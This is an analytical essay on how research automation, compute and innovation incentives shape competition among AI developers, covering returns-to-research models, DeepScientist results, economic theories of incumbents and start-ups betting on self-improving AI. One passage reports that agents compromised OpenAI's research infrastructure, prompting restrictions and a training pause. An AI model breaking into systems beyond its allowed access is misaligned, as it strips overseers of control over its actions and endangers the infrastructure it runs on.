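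How much a private model helps depends on what rivals can use instead. Suppose a rival rents the leader's public model six weeks after the leader's own researchers got it. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every four months, the leader's internal model can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the rented one can. A rival that relies on open models is a further four months behind, so the leader's model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as that rival's can. These delays come from different companies, so the figures only give a sense of scale. Renting closes most of the gap in model quality if the leader sells a version that is equally good at AI research. It may not, since Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in that field.

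A developer with weak models can still have good research automation if it can use a competitor's models. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up Google DeepMind much less than Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google's models are worse at coding and research. But it mentions that Google's staff may be using Anthropic's models as part of a deal over computing power. The essay also considers it possible that Anthropic's public models were better than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, a start-up that rented Anthropic's models could have had better research agents than OpenAI's staff had.

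Companies also can't always use their own private models. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restricted its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. The share of chips going to Astra-class experiments then fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI moved most of that computing to other models, but its researchers had less access to their best model.

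### The cost of running many agents

Access to the same model is worth less to a developer that can't afford to run it as much. OpenAI's heaviest users reached $23,000 of agent use a day by November, according to Udinmwen. A start-up with ten researchers who each used $7,000 a day, OpenAI's 90th percentile in August, would pay about $17.5 million for a year of 250 working days. At the median of $600, it would pay $1.5 million.

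OpenAI does not pay those prices, but it gives up chips it could otherwise use for customers or experiments. A rival that rents has to pay the seller's margin on top of the cost of the chips, and part of that money helps the seller buy more chips. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets reinforce each other, because researchers get time to work out how to use a new model and then enough computing to use it that way at scale.

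Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The figure is believable for an individual customer, since $7,000 a day is about 10,000 times the daily price of a $20 monthly subscription. It doesn't apply to Google or Meta, which can afford to give their researchers as many agents as OpenAI does.

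More agents also do not help equally with every task. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents that failed to write acceptable conference papers each had $3,000 to spend over six days. That is less than half of what one heavy user at OpenAI uses in a day, yet the agents left most of it unspent. A larger budget would have helped only if they had used it to try again.

Spending is growing quickly at the richest developers, and at fairly similar rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued for a year, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third relative to OpenAI's. That would be a real advantage, but far too small by itself to shut OpenAI out,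 and much of the money goes to serving customers rather than research.

Developers with few chips are in a worse position. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A Chinese laboratory can download an open model for free, but it needs chips to run thousands of copies and test the resulting ideas. The top few companies therefore probably have modest private advantages over one another in research automation, and much larger ones over everybody else.

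### Faster progress does not identify its source

Evidence from inside the companies supports a large increase in speed at Anthropic and probably at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about new paradigms, because benchmark scores can rise for different reasons.

Capability scores alone can't show whether progress sped up because of a paradigm shift, automation or a wave of hiring. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. In a related analysis, it saw acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which came from a new method that people had discovered. Anthropic's index has sped up by about as much since October 2025.

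No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has privately found another paradigm shift, though the AECI would have risen in much the same way if it had. METR's interviews suggest that AI mostly helps people do more of the research they already wanted to do, and OpenAI's agents still do very little of the high-level planning. Both findings fit faster refinement of existing methods better than an automated search for new ones.

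Counting paradigm shifts would not settle the question soon either. The six best-known ones from 2012 to 2024 came about once every two years. At that rate, the chance that a year passes without a new one is about 61%. If automation had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 37%. Whether a breakthrough occurs in a given year is therefore only weak evidence about whether automation has helped.

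## How much does extra research effort buy?

A developer with ten times as many automated researchers as its rivals will probably not make ten times as many discoveries. Copies of the same AI repeat each other's work, people have already made many of the easier discoveries, and researchers of any kind need computers to test their ideas.

### More copies, harder ideas

Economists call duplicated work among parallel researchers "stepping on toes" and represent it with its own exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by n makes progress n^λ times as fast, so if λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. This duplication is one reason for a low b in the model of the race.

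Improving AI researchers may help more than running extra copies of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises models that add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work a given computer can do on those tasks. If some tasks require a better AI model, a rival can't make up for having weaker ones by running more copies.

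Ideas also get harder to find, because nobody can discover the same thing twice and developers tend to try the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains already used up include removing repeated text from training data and correcting the balance between data and model size. A rival that is behind may still have easy improvements to make, so this tends to shrink a lead within one method. A new paradigm brings new easy improvements, and whoever discovers it gets the first try at them. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), each method has limited room for improvement, so self-reinforcing progress eventually dies down unless a major advance creates more room.

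### When progress pays for more progress

One way to weigh these limits against AI's own contribution comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. When they make the software more efficient, the same chips can run more researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter

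r = λ / β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If r is 1.2 and we ignore duplication, doubling total research makes the software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 87% of the time the last one took. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows to only 1.7 times its size, and the next doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Progress therefore accelerates by itself when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

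Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought judged that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns this into a forecast. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900 while the supply of computing stays the same. Forethought assumes that software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast (median 8) and that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 (median 1.2). In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace then fit into less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years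 do. Forethought admits that guesswork strongly influences these numbers. The model also leaves out paradigm shifts, although Forethought thinks that making 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a paradigm shift.

Who would lead depends more on the assumed initial speed-up than on r. If 900 times the labour makes progress 8 times as fast, speed rises with labour to the power of about 0.3. Suppose a leader has four times as many automated researchers as each of four rivals, but no more computing for experiments. If the same exponent held for paradigm shifts, the leader would have a 28% chance of finding the next one. Its chance would be 20% if all five developers were equal, and 50% if it kept its larger workforce and discoveries rose in proportion to labour. Forethought's lowest and highest speed-ups imply chances of 22% and 34%, instead of 28%.

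Newer estimates of r are close to the threshold. Tadepalli's central figure is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability, because the data are so noisy. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

By the rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI became four times as useful to researchers between those two models, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, each point added only about 9%. However, the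 gain per point seems to be rising, and Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates by October.

Fast progress does not show that r is above 1 because, as Burtsev points out, a developer can speed up by adding people and computers even if each improvement contributes little to the next. Burtsev's own measure, the reproduction number, compares how much a gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Gains compound if the number is above 1, but the time needed to develop each generation limits how fast. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the developer adds.

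Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can have self-reinforcing progress together when none would have it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-reinforcing progress. In that case, a leader that cut itself off from other people's results could end its own acceleration.

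### Ten times the researchers on the same computers

The most disputed limit is compute for experiments. Extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of it by choosing experiments more carefully, catching errors before a long run, and testing on smaller models. Sceptics reply that researchers still have to run large experiments eventually.

Economists represent the disagreement with a production function. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. If both matter equally at the start, research output is

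output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The table shows what happens to output when labour increases but compute does not.

| How well labour replaces compute | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| Moderately | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
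| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Increasing both inputs tenfold would raise output tenfold in every row. If σ is 0.5, adding researchers alone could at most double output. Forethought's forecast uses a σ of 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations.

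Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, because a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute as those models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, automated researchers could keep speeding up on a fixed supply of chips, provided ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly, but if the second is right, the lack of large experiments would almost certainly prevent that.

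Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit is less impressive than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. The wrong ratio could distort both results, but only if the true ratio changed over the years.

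In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that compute matters but is not a rigid limit. However, people imagining a loss of compute may not be good judges of what would happen with 900 times the labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. This would at least test labour and compute in the same way.

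Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms can relieve the shortage. Forethought expects them to reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this gain doesn't occur, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more effective, so a realistic test still takes the same share of a developer's computing.

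A shortage of compute probably limits the search for some paradigm shifts more than it limits refining existing methods, because small experiments can miss a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. A compute shortage would have mattered less for discovering the transformer, which did well even in small tests.

Automated researchers also run on chips that could run experiments instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that keeps adding agents will eventually have too few chips left to test what they propose.

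### Five thousand ideas, 21 successes

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide unusually direct evidence of what automated effort yields. Their system started from recent human methods for three tasks and tried to beat them. In each round, it studied the weaknesses of existing methods and proposed new ideas. A language model then scored the ideas, and a coding agent tested the most promising one. The system used more than 20,000 GPU hours, and three human experts checked its results.

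| Task | Ideas | Tested | Successes | Successes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which AI agent in a group caused a failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1 |
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Running language models faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6 |

The system needed about 53 tests for each success. It did worst at making language models run faster, which engineers had already optimised heavily. Its best method was only 1.9% faster than the human one. We would expect this if ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

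Choosing what to test made a large difference. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 random ideas for each task, almost none succeeded. About 60% of the 300 failed tests they examined had ended early because of errors in the code. A developer with better coding agents could therefore get more discoveries from the same ideas, which gives the leader an advantage.

In a separate one-week test, Weng and colleagues varied the number of GPUs. One or two GPUs produced no successes, four produced one, eight produced four, and 16 produced 11, which they describe as nearly linear. The counts are compatible with strict proportionality, under which the 16 successes across all five set-ups would have included about two, four and eight from the three largest. The good result may be partly due to using each GPU to work on a different weakness of the existing method and regularly sharing findings between them.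 Both practices reduce duplication, but a search with 16,000 GPUs might run out of different weaknesses to work on.

### Does a larger search find rare discoveries?

The successes in *DeepScientist* were improvements to particular methods, and paradigm shifts are much rarer. Rarity alone does not cause diminishing returns. If one in a million independent ideas led to a new paradigm, a developer that tested ideas twice as fast would find one in half the time on average.

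The cost of testing is a bigger obstacle. Weng and colleagues consider their approach impractical for pretraining large models, because tests are expensive and few succeed. Suppose a useful test of a new training method costs $1 million. At 53 tests per success, a modest improvement would cost $53 million. If paradigm shifts were a hundred times rarer, finding one would cost $5.3 billion, about half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. These prices are hypothetical, but they show how one of the richest developers could afford a search that a university could not.

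A larger search also helps only if it can reach the right idea, which all the copies of one model may overlook.

How much a larger search improves the best idea found depends on how unequal ideas are in value. If their value followed a bell curve, the best of a million ideas would be only about 1.5 times as far above average as the best of a thousand. A larger search helps much more if a few ideas are hundreds of times as valuable as the rest. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates seem closer to this second case, since the transformer was far more valuable at large scale than any other change they tested. However, nobody knows how many ideas researchers tried before finding it.

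*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to expect less from automation here. AI probably helps most where testing takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. The benefit of improving only the easily tested parts soon runs out, as Amdahl's law implies. If two parts of a system each use half the resources and AI cuts one part's use by 90%, the total falls by 45%. Eliminating that part's use entirely would save only another five percentage points. Automated researchers might therefore produce a burst of refinements without getting much closer to a major breakthrough. The paper also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover something much more general, such as an efficient way to learn while in use.

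### Who has the computers?

If compute limits research, the developer with the most compute has an advantage over the one with the cleverest AI. Suppose developer A's superior AI gives it ten units of research labour, but it has only one unit of compute, while developer B has three units of each. With σ at 2.58, A produces 4.6 units of research to B's 3. If the chance of discovery rises in proportion to research output, A has a 61% chance of making the discovery before B. That chance falls to 38% with σ at 0.5 and to 25% with σ at zero.

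Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, August 2026). At the start of 2026, OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic had slightly less, and both were on course to exceed 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Patel estimates that they are taking about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. They can outbid others because they earn more from each chip.

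The prediction for 2028 depends on the two companies' share of new capacity jumping again, from 45% to 70% or 80%. With Dylan Patel's figures for worldwide construction, they would then have nearly 90 of roughly 200 gigawatts. That is a little under half of the electrical power, but perhaps more than half of the computing, since newer chips do several times as much with each watt. If their share stayed at 45%, they would have only about a third of the power.

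Dylan Patel doubts that such a jump could happen at near current prices. Computing capacity now rents for about $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and the two companies might have to pay $25 million to $50 million. Google, Meta and Amazon may also prefer to keep their chips, and regulation could stop the two companies from selling the models that would pay for the extra capacity. Compute is also much less concentrated to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

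Much of this capacity goes to research. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading companies use about half of their compute for testing ideas, a tenth for developing the final models and the rest for customers. He expects the customers' share to shrink. With 5 gigawatts each, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 2.5 gigawatts each for research. That much research compute would make it more likely that one of them finds the next paradigm, but it wouldn't favour either, since they have similar amounts.

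The best evidence that compute is not decisive comes from China. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have only 100 to 200 megawatts each for all purposes. Their models are still not far behind, and Patel concludes that the difference in compute does not matter very much at present. But these companies can follow methods that others have already shown to work, which takes far fewer failed experiments than discovering those methods. Their results show that a developer can stay close to the leaders with little compute, but are weaker evidence that it could discover the next paradigm first.

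## Would the leader look for the idea that replaces its own?

A developer with the most chips and the best automated researchers may still miss the next paradigm if it uses them to refine the method it already sells. It can then be less likely than a smaller rival to make the discovery. How hard it searches for a new paradigm depends on what it would gain by finding one, and economists have disagreed about this for decades.

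### Two answers from economics

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to a company that has no profits to lose. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from the current method, and whoever owned a better one would earn 150. An outsider who invented it would gain 150, but the leader would gain only 50, because the new profit would replace the old one. Economists now call this the replacement effect. Even a perfectly rational leader would therefore spend less on the search than an outsider would.

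Arrow's monopolist faced no risk that somebody else would make the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that risk in a 1982 paper on pre-emptive patenting. Suppose a monopoly earns 100, but two competitors would earn only 40 each because competition lowers prices. If an entrant gets the invention, the incumbent's profit falls from 100 to 40, so the incumbent will pay up to 60 to prevent this. The entrant will pay at most 40. The incumbent therefore wins the bidding, even if it never uses the invention. The same result holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together.

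*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982) reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, spending more raises the chance of making a discovery soon but doesn't guarantee it, as in the race between AI developers. If the invention would make the old product worthless, the incumbent spends less than a challenger and is therefore less likely to make the discovery. The incumbent has less to gain because success would end the profits it already earns from the old product.

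### What happens if the leader does nothing

The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if the incumbent doesn't invest. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the entrant then gets the invention for certain. The incumbent's old profits will shrink whether or not it invests, so protecting them is no reason to hold back. In Reinganum's, there may be no discovery this year, in which case the incumbent earns another 100 that it would have given up by making the discovery itself.

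They also make different assumptions about the old product, which survives in Gilbert and Newbery's example but not in Reinganum's. Losing the old product doesn't by itself make the incumbent's incentive weaker than an outsider's. If the discovery were certain and made the old product worthless, both would pay up to 150 for it. The incumbent's incentive is weaker only when the discovery is also uncertain.

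A simplified calculation for a single year puts both cases on one scale. Let p be the chance that a rival makes the discovery this year if the leader doesn't. The most that the leader would pay to have it is

- 60p, if the old method survives and the new one would only add a competitor
- 150 − 100(1 − p) = 50 + 100p, if the new method makes the old one worthless

An outsider would pay up to 40 in the first case and 150 in the second.

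| Chance that a rival finds it this year | Leader pays up to, if the old method survives (outsider: 40) | Leader pays up to, if the old method becomes worthless (outsider: 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 18% | 11 | 68 |
| 86% | 52 | 136 |
| 100% | 60 | 150 |

The two middle rows use the earlier example of four rivals. In one row, each rival finds a paradigm shift once every 20 years on average. In the other, automation has multiplied everyone's effort by ten.

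If automation made discovery more predictable, it seems that it would move AI towards Gilbert and Newbery's case. A leader that expected any well-equipped rival to find the next architecture within a year of automated search would have little reason to protect its old profits. This inference comes from two models that had nothing to do with AI, and it may be wrong. So far, automated researchers have made refinements fairly reliably but haven't found a new paradigm. However, the middle rows suggest that the leader's incentive would change even if discovery stayed unpredictable, as long as rivals made discoveries more often.

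If discovery is predictable, the leader might also get the next paradigm without having any reason to hurry. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, when a race involves no uncertainty, rivals drop out as soon as one firm is slightly ahead. The leader can then introduce the new method when it suits its existing business, which brings back Arrow's problem. But if past research gives no firm a head start, none can pull ahead, and all compete hard until one makes the discovery.

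### Buying the discovery instead

A leader could also let others search and then buy what they find. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly ruled out such sales. If inventors can sell their patents, an entrant that is better at research wins the race. In the example, an entrant with the invention would earn 40 by competing, and the incumbent would pay up to 60 to avoid the competition. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off, so the entrant sells the invention to the incumbent.

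Something like this happened after 2012, when Google hired the three Toronto researchers behind the breakthrough in image recognition. But an AI paradigm may be harder to sell than a patent. Arrow pointed out in the same 1962 paper that a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. A buyer can also use a training method inside its own data centres without the inventor seeing it. These problems may be one reason large AI companies so often buy the start-up or hire its researchers.

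Easy copying can also strengthen the leader's incentive. *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital* (Ruble, 2017) finds that competition generally gives firms more reason to innovate than monopoly does. But if there is even a small chance of imitation, a monopolist can value a sufficiently pioneering idea more highly. This is more likely in fast-growing and volatile industries, which describes AI well. The paper is an unfinished draft, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

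### Does a new paradigm really destroy the leader's profits?

Arrow's and Reinganum's arguments apply to AI only to the extent that a new method would wipe out the leader's current earnings, and it may not wipe out much. A replacement for the transformer would make much of a developer's technical knowledge obsolete, but the developer would still have its customers, data centres and brand. OpenAI could sell its first reasoning model to existing ChatGPT subscribers. AI companies also replace their own models every few months, so they have few long-lived products to protect. When Google's researchers invented the transformer, it replaced a translation system rather than the search advertising that funded their work.

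A leader may also neglect the search because it builds and tests its research automation on the current method. In its write-up of the August experiment on automated research, Prime Intellect described how the leading companies run such tests. Anthropic has its models optimise the training of a model on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the NanoGPT speedrun with a single GPU for less than a day. These tests are cheap to run and easy to score, and they reward improvements to a method that people have already chosen. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from this kind of contest would carry over to real models. A company that trained its automated researchers to do well on such tests would probably make them excellent at refining existing methods, and might not notice that they were poor at anything else.

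The leader also has customers waiting to use its chips. At the current rent of $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, moving 100 megawatts from customers to a speculative search would cost roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in lost income. A start-up without customers has no such income to lose.

Dylan Patel estimates that the leading companies already use about half of their compute to test ideas, so they could search for a new paradigm without taking compute from customers. The harder choice is how to divide research compute between that search and refining current methods. A refinement may produce a measurable improvement in the next model within weeks, whereas a search may produce nothing for years, and a company only two months ahead could lose its lead in the meantime. Automation might ease this choice by reducing the compute that refinement needs, leaving more for riskier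 work, or it might make refinement so productive that nobody wanted to do anything else.

### When leads grow from one race to the next

A leader that wins one race must decide how much effort to put into the next. Economists' models of such repeated races differ on whether leads tend to grow.

Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1993) modelled two firms that compete indefinitely, with profits that depend on the gap between them. Each firm can spend money to move the gap in its favour. They found several forces, but the main one pushes the gap towards the point where the firms' combined profit is highest. In Gilbert and Newbery's example, two level firms earn 40 each, while a dominant firm earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. The leader therefore gains 60 by moving from level to dominant, while the follower gains only 40 by drawing level again. Because the leader has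 more to gain, it spends more, and its lead tends to grow.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors (2005) got a different pattern by assuming that copying limits the lead. In their model, a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because whenever it takes another step, the follower automatically copies the previous one. The leader gains nothing from further research and stops, while the follower keeps trying to catch up. Research is most intense when firms are level and competition is fierce, because one step forward lets a firm escape low profits. But too much competition can reduce research, because a follower then gains little from drawing level. Among British companies from the 1970s to the 1990s, innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, which fits the model.

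Neither model allows a follower to jump straight past the leader, which a paradigm shift might make possible. Reinganum allowed this in later work on a series of innovations, where each winner has a monopoly only until someone finds the next, better invention. The current monopolist has less reason to search than its challengers, so one of them soon replaces it.

AI at the end of 2026 looks most like the level firms in Aghion and colleagues' model. OpenAI and Anthropic were close together at the top of public rankings, and others could copy new methods within months. Both therefore have strong reasons to look for something that would put them clearly ahead. If one of them got far ahead, its incentive to keep looking would depend on how quickly rivals could copy it. If they could copy it quickly, it would have little to gain from another step, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. Slower copying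 would make its position more like that of the leader in Budd and colleagues' model, whose lead grows. So the leader's interest in new paradigms is probably strongest while its lead is small.

### Start-ups that automate research

If the leaders neglected new ideas, we would expect some of their researchers to leave and pursue those ideas elsewhere. Several prominent researchers have done so, although people also leave for money or independence, and some leave start-ups to join the leaders. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI.

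Recursive Superintelligence bets that AI can learn to improve itself by running open-ended experiments, with each result leading to the next experiment. Its founders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that it raised more than $650 million within a few months. According to Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS* (2026), investors valued it at $4.65 billion in May, and it will spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud computing over several years. At current rents, that would pay for only about 27 to 41 megawatts if it were all spent in one year.

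Its chief executive, Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, presented the first results in July.

| Test | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a small language model after five minutes of training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Time to train a small language model to a fixed error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 pieces of GPU code (1 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

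In the first test, the system added tables that store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring word fragments, and let the network learn how much of that information to mix into its attention mechanism. The network could then use very local patterns with little computation, and it reached the previous quality 1.3 times as fast. This goes beyond tuning because it changes the architecture, but it resembles existing techniques. All three results are refinements on verifiable tasks.

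When he announced the Amazon deal, Socher said the system could outperform years of human optimisation. That is true of these leaderboards, but in the second case the improvement was 2.2 seconds. Socher also distinguishes this work from full self-improvement, in which a system would find its own weaknesses and change its own training and software. Jeff Clune, a co-founder, told Schlak he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI still judges its own results badly.

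Discovery Loop makes a similar bet with more money. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had also worked at Google for many years. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean explained that the company wants to automate the cycle of experiments in science and engineering, starting with machine learning, where it can be its own first customer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that the company plans to improve its own AI architectures first, and that Google is providing money and computing power.

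Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026) announced that the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion by December. Its investors included Google's parent company, Alphabet. HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, and that Dean considers its staff at least ten times as productive per person as teams the founders have seen elsewhere. Dean didn't say what measures he based that figure on. At ten times the productivity, 43 people would do the work of 430, far fewer than the thousands at a leading company. The number of loops also doesn't show whether any of them found something important.

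Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, bets on doing more with less. In announcing its laboratory for self-improving AI, Sakana AI argued that Japan can't win by having the most chips, and that it should instead build systems that learn a lot from few experiments. Its earlier work includes several examples:

- In 2024 a language model discovered DiscoPOP, a new way to train models on people's preferences.
- In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, more than doubled its score on a test of software engineering.
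- Also in 2025, ShinkaEvolve solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 attempts, and found a better way to spread work across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model.

These results are closer to research on AI itself than most automated mathematics is, but they too improve existing methods. Because Sakana AI plans to publish openly, a leader could adopt its efficient search methods and run them on far more chips. Sakana AI gains an advantage only if large developers are slow to copy it, or if the best ideas need so few experiments that extra chips hardly matter.

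All three companies are betting on research automation, which is also what the leaders are best at. These companies can put everything into the search, which is their advantage, but a leader can match them with a small share of its resources. At current rents, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would pay for 80 to 120 megawatts for one year if the company spent it all on computing. If Dylan Patel's estimates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 2,500 megawatts for research at the end of 2026. A leader that put 5% of that into new paradigms would match what Discovery Loop could rent with all its money. Google's support narrows this gap, but also makes Discovery Loop less of an outsider.

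### Start-ups that bet on a different kind of AI

Other new companies also think that current models lack something basic. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by 2025 it had raised about $3 billion from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia. In the November 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that today's models learn far less from each example than people do, and that fixing this requires new ideas. The company had no products then, so it could use nearly all its computing for research, and he thought this made the gap with larger companies smaller than it looks. He declined to say what the ideas were, which may protect them but makes the company's progress impossible to judge from outside.

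Yann LeCun, who has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. The company works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and what effect an action would have. They do this in a simplified internal form instead of predicting every pixel or word. The best-known evidence for the approach is V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of video. After training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. That is promising for robotics, but it doesn't show that such a model could overtake language models at mathematics or programming. LeCun also invested personally in Discovery Loop, so even a prominent critic of today's language models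 is backing more than one approach.

Smaller companies are making similar claims. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes Accelerated Understanding, whose two founders had been candidates to lead Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. In August 2026 they introduced what they call a different type of AI model, which can take in and produce more information than a single computer might be able to handle.

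Companies like these are the most likely to bear out the chance hypothesis, because they look where the leaders' automated researchers probably don't. But they still have to show that their ideas work at scale, and most unusual ideas fail.

### A start-up's discovery with a leader's model

In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved one of the most important open conjectures in quantum computing. It used an Anthropic model that is not available to the public, so the case is a useful test of how independent an outsider can be.

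The conjecture is about yes-or-no questions on a long string of random bits. An ordinary computer reads the bits one at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each read over many positions. If the quantum computer makes T reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial is either nearly constant or substantially influenced by at least one bit, however long the string is. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly mattered. It would need more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more, at least for most strings.

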